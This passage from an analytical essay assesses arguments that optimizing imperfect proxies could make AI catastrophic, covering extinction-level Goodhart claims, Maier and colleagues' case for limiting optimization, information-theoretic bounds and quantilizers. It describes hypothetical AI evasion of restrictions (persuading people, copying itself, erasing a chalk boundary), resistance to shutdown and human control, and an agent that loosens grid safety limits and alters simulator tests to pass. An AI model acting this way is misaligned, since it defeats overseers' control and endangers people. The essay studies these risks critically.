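When the errors in the job candidates' test scores followed a bell curve, harder selection kept raising average ability, so that case supports only the claim that the proxy overstates the goal. With heavy-tailed errors, hard selection lost almost all of its earlier gain, but average ability never fell below that of the whole pool. The simulated cars that blocked an on-ramp to raise average speed did leave traffic worse than before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe overoptimization as using a metric so heavily that more optimization is "ineffective or harmful", which is a much weaker condition than catastrophe.

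Nobody has observed the kind of catastrophe that the strongest claim predicts, so the case for it must rest on inference. *The Veto Variable* is unusually open about this. It cites Gao and colleagues' experiments for the finding that quality peaks and then falls, but it labels the further idea as its own inference: a capable system's easiest way to get a high score may involve acting on the people who define and enforce that score.

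A prediction of extinction needs still more support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why intervention and adaptation would fail and why nobody would survive, with separate evidence for each step.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's law

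The strongest claim is the "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate in *Extinction Risks from AI*. It holds that "virtually any goal specification" would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether this hypothesis is true.

They call this the weak version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimization. Each goal may have some fatal amount of optimization, but that amount could be far beyond anything a real system can exert, so somebody who thinks AI is quite safe could accept the hypothesis. It would be much more alarming if a single achievable amount were fatal for almost every goal. The word "virtually" is needed because a system whose only goal is to switch itself off at once would presumably harm nobody.

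The argument that Kovarik and colleagues examine has four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. Unless something constrains it, a system with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object, which could give the system a reason to remove them first.
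4. Restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful system. It could act through people, build other machines, disable the restriction, or do something its designers had not foreseen.

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to follow its instructions, copy itself to a nearby computer over WiFi, or rub out the chalk.

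Only the step about imperfect specification is clearly an instance of Goodhart's law. The competition for resources resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a robot drains every feature that its proxy omits. The other two steps, about how much people depend on their surroundings and how powerful the system is, would need separate support even if every proxy in history had failed.

### What a model would have to contain

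Kovarik and colleagues ask what kind of formal model could test this argument. They compare it to a dispute about a rocket that points straight at the Moon. One person says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test that argument, however accurate it is in other ways. By the same reasoning, a model for testing the argument about extinction has to meet these conditions:

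- What people care about is not a basic element of the model. A model in which the system chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails this condition.
- The system can alter or dismantle almost anything. The virtual rooms of the conference software Gather Town fail, because their contents are inert.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction. Crashing the boat in CoastRunners does not count.
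- The model allows at least one way round restrictions. It might include other agents who respond flexibly, let the system copy itself, place the restrictions inside the world the system can change, or contain dynamics that its designer does not know about.
- Whoever designed or chose the model did so mainly because it was a reasonably accurate picture of the real situation.

Even a model that meets all these conditions permits a proof only if an outstanding team of experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal. They could do this for some variants of poker, but not for the real world or a full simulation of it.

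Each condition makes such a proof harder. If happiness is not a basic element, the model has to represent people in enough detail to include what happiness depends on. If the system can dismantle things, all those details can change. A world of 300 parts, each either intact or dismantled, has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a proof would need some structure that made most of those states irrelevant. If there are other agents, the proof also requires predicting how they will respond.

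Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it is real, might be invisible to current scientific methods, because the alternative to theory is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI. They do not prove that no solvable model exists, and they allow that researchers could split the argument into parts and study each with a manageable model.

Simple theorems offer limited evidence for or against predictions of catastrophe. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content platform, community well-being is one of the basic quantities, no outcome represents extinction, and the system faces no restrictions that it could evade. The theorem can support the idea that optimization depletes features omitted from the objective, but not the rest of the argument for catastrophe. A simple model in which optimization goes well is likewise no evidence against extinction if extinction could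 not have happened in the model. The difficulty of testing the prediction of catastrophe is also not a reason to believe it.

### The case for a limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues go further and argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They start from what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that actually achieves the best possible value of its training objective. Let L be a model's average loss over all the situations it will meet in use, f* the best possible model and f̂ the one that training produces. Then

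L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimization error arises because training ends before it finds the best network for its data. Estimation error arises because the data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero. Maier and colleagues argue that in practice none of them is zero.

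The objective is also only a proxy for the developer's goal. Maier and colleagues therefore consider all the networks that training might produce, keep the share that scores highest on the proxy, and ask how well those networks achieve the goal as that share shrinks. The answer depends on the tail of the proxy's error, which can't be observed, and they treat a decline as the plausible default.

Their argument for a loss of control also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any aim. They infer that training for high performance will favour systems that do both. They expect it to favour resistance to human control as well, because that control gets in the way of some high-scoring behaviour. They cite philosophers who dispute that this is inevitable. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin,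 or restricting the size of the network.

The claim that some error always remains is hard to dispute, but the existence of an error does not determine its effect. Maier and colleagues treat the thickness of the error's tail as the main factor, while noting that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. No matter how heavy the tail is, the goal can end up below its starting average only if the error depends on the goal in a damaging way.

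Maier and colleagues also give no figure for their safety margin, which would have to be measured from a breaking point that they say nobody can locate in advance. If losing control would be irreversible, not knowing where it would happen is a good reason for caution. But the case for caution rests mostly on the size of the possible loss, and it would apply to any technology with an unknown and irreversible failure point. In a summary for an online forum, they write that pushing optimization too far "likely leads to" catastrophic failures, which is a stronger claim than the paper's "plausible default".

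### Catastrophe from too little information

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* replaces the unknown tail with a quantity we can at least define, which is how much information the proxy contains about the goal. The paper concerns objectives that score outcomes, such as whether a disease is cured, and not the actions that led to them.

In its model, a designer fixes a proxy U before the system learns about the world. The system then learns how likely each policy is to produce each outcome and chooses the policy with the highest average U. The goal V gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The definition of catastrophe uses three levels of average V:

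- The contemporary value V₀ is the best that a policy can achieve if nobody used any information about the world or the goal to choose it. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there.
- The primordial value V̄ is the best that a system can achieve if it knows the world but maximizes a reward function containing no information about the world or the goal. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The paper assumes that V̄ is not negative, and writes σ̄ for the standard deviation of V in this case.
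- The safety threshold V† can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀. Anything below it counts as catastrophic.

Since the threshold can be as high as V₀, a result slightly worse than the untrained robot's can count as a catastrophe. The paper is meant to address much larger losses, but the theorem does not require them.

The paper also defines the attainability of an outcome as the highest probability with which a system that knows the world could bring it about, averaged over the worlds that might turn out to be real. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem assumes that V takes independent values for different outcomes, all drawn from the same distribution, and that V is independent of what is attainable. If the system nevertheless reaches an average V of at least V†, then

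I(V; U) ≥ d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

Here I(V; U) is the information in bits that the proxy carries about the goal, and d(a, b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A special case explains the division by p. Suppose outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before knowing which one, so the highest-scoring outcome in every group has to be reasonably safe. This takes at least d bits per group, and because the values are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others.

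If V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then d is about 4 and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a modest file, but one human choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 4 billion choices. The largest of Aouad and colleagues' experiments used 300,000 comparisons.

The paper's estimates are far larger. It suggests that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer would need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes. However, finding some safe outcome takes far less information than specifying a particular one. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, 40 bits are enough to find one, however long its full description would be. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

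The assumption of independent values matters even more. Under it, a system that learns how bad one blackout is learns nothing about another that is nearly identical. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second theorem in which similar outcomes are grouped, all outcomes in a group have the same value, and p is the attainability of the most attainable group. It argues that p would hardly change, on the assumption that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is.

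Suppose instead that a group contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. At least one is then attainable about 63% of the time, and the bound in the example drops from 4 billion bits to about 6. This assumption seems closer to how people value many things. An electricity company, for example, does not mind which of countless uneventful years it gets. A bound of 6 bits gives no reason to think a safe proxy is hard to write, though it does not show that writing one is easy.

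In the paper's electricity example, an agent that maintains a power grid's software earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests, which serve as a proxy for an uneventful year. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch this fault after discovering it, but according to the paper, there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance.

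A further theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, covers systems under limited pressure. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best policies that anyone could choose without information. The system picks the mixture of policies P that maximizes

λ · (average U under P) − KL(P‖P₀)

where KL is the same divergence that developers use as a penalty in training, and λ is the optimization pressure. If some of the policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits there is some proxy containing no more than that, and some λ above zero, for which the average V exceeds V₀. The theorem establishes that a good pairing exists. It does not tell a developer who already has a proxy which λ to use, or how much she would gain.

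Both results about catastrophe concern a fixed proxy and a system that fully maximizes it. Developers usually train current systems for a limited time and then freeze them. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that such systems do not explicitly optimize an objective when people use them, and it does not settle when they might behave as if they did.

### How much pressure, and on which proxies?

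Results about the limit do not show when anything will go wrong. Neth notes that estimating a rate of decline would require assumptions about the path optimization takes. He quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but adds that it would be foolish to rely on being dead before the proxies fail.

A railway example from Cross and colleagues shows how much the amount of optimization pressure can matter. Two switches at a junction have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy could give the correct value to the other three settings but the highest value to the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can still lead a perfect maximizer to choose the crash.

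Cross and colleagues recommend looking at quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best-scoring share of their options instead of taking the best one. If a quantilizer picks evenly from the top 1% of the million settings, it chooses the crash about once in 10,500 attempts. That might still be too often for a railway, and the method is much less reassuring if the proxy overrates many bad settings. Still, a flawed proxy that is disastrous when a system always picks the top-scoring setting can be nearly harmless when a quantilizer uses it.

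We also don't know how likely training is to produce a proxy that peaks at a crash. To estimate this, Cross and colleagues would need a probability distribution over proxies. They consider one that favours simple functions, since neural networks seem to favour them too, but the probability of a given function would then depend heavily on how they measured simplicity.

Other work supports the reply that not every proxy becomes harmful. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that when errors are independent and have light tails, a developer optimizing the proxy "can go full speed ahead". *All I know is Goodhart* argues that an agent that expects its proxy to fail in a particular way will not simply maximize it. It also argues that this expectation alone greatly reduces the damage, though it is not enough to identify the right goal.

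People can also revise a proxy or stop optimizing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes continual learning of human preferences as a promising way to reduce the burden on the initial proxy. Neth has doubts about each of these remedies. Using several proxies helps only if they do not all miss the same unmeasurable feature. If the harm is delayed, people who wait for things to get worse may stop too late. They would also have to know why things got worse, since a natural disaster can make a useful policy look harmful.

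Neth finds stopping plausible in public policy, although laws or institutions may keep a failing policy going. With AI, stopping also requires that the system let people switch it off. He thinks this is probably easier than building a perfect proxy. Kovarik and colleagues add that repeated feedback can itself become a target. If developers continually train a system on human approval, it is in effect maximizing approval over the long term.

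These doubts are good reasons not to rely on noticing trouble in time, but they do not show that people will fail to notice it. How much warning there would be is an empirical question that none of the theorems resolves.

### What human precedents add

Human cases can be evidence for or against a proof's premises, though they can't affect its validity. They are good evidence that people leave important things out when they write down a goal. Soviet planners tried measuring output by weight, number and value, and under each measure factories had an incentive to neglect something the planners wanted. This evidence applies fairly well to AI, because the omissions were the planners' own and would have been there whatever kind of agent had to meet the targets.

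The precedents offer much less support for the idea that restrictions will fail. Officials in Hanoi could cancel the rat bounty when inspectors found the farms, and Chicago could retest classes under supervision. These regulators kept the power to change the rules, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on regulators of AI losing that power. The people gaming the measures also needed a functioning society as much as anyone else.

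Some targets set for people did serious damage, as when Soviet officials slaughtered breeding stock to deliver the meat they had promised. Others worked, including the English targets for hospital waiting times. Neth argues that AI could be worse than either because training applies a great deal of optimization pressure and a single system may operate across the whole planet. These are differences from the human cases, so we cannot learn from the human record how much they matter.

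Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so the lack of a precedent is not reassuring. Past cases of Goodhart's law may also make fraud look easier to detect than it would be with AI. Soviet factory directors often needed accomplices, and workers who knew the truth could grumble about it, but an AI system might not need anyone's help.
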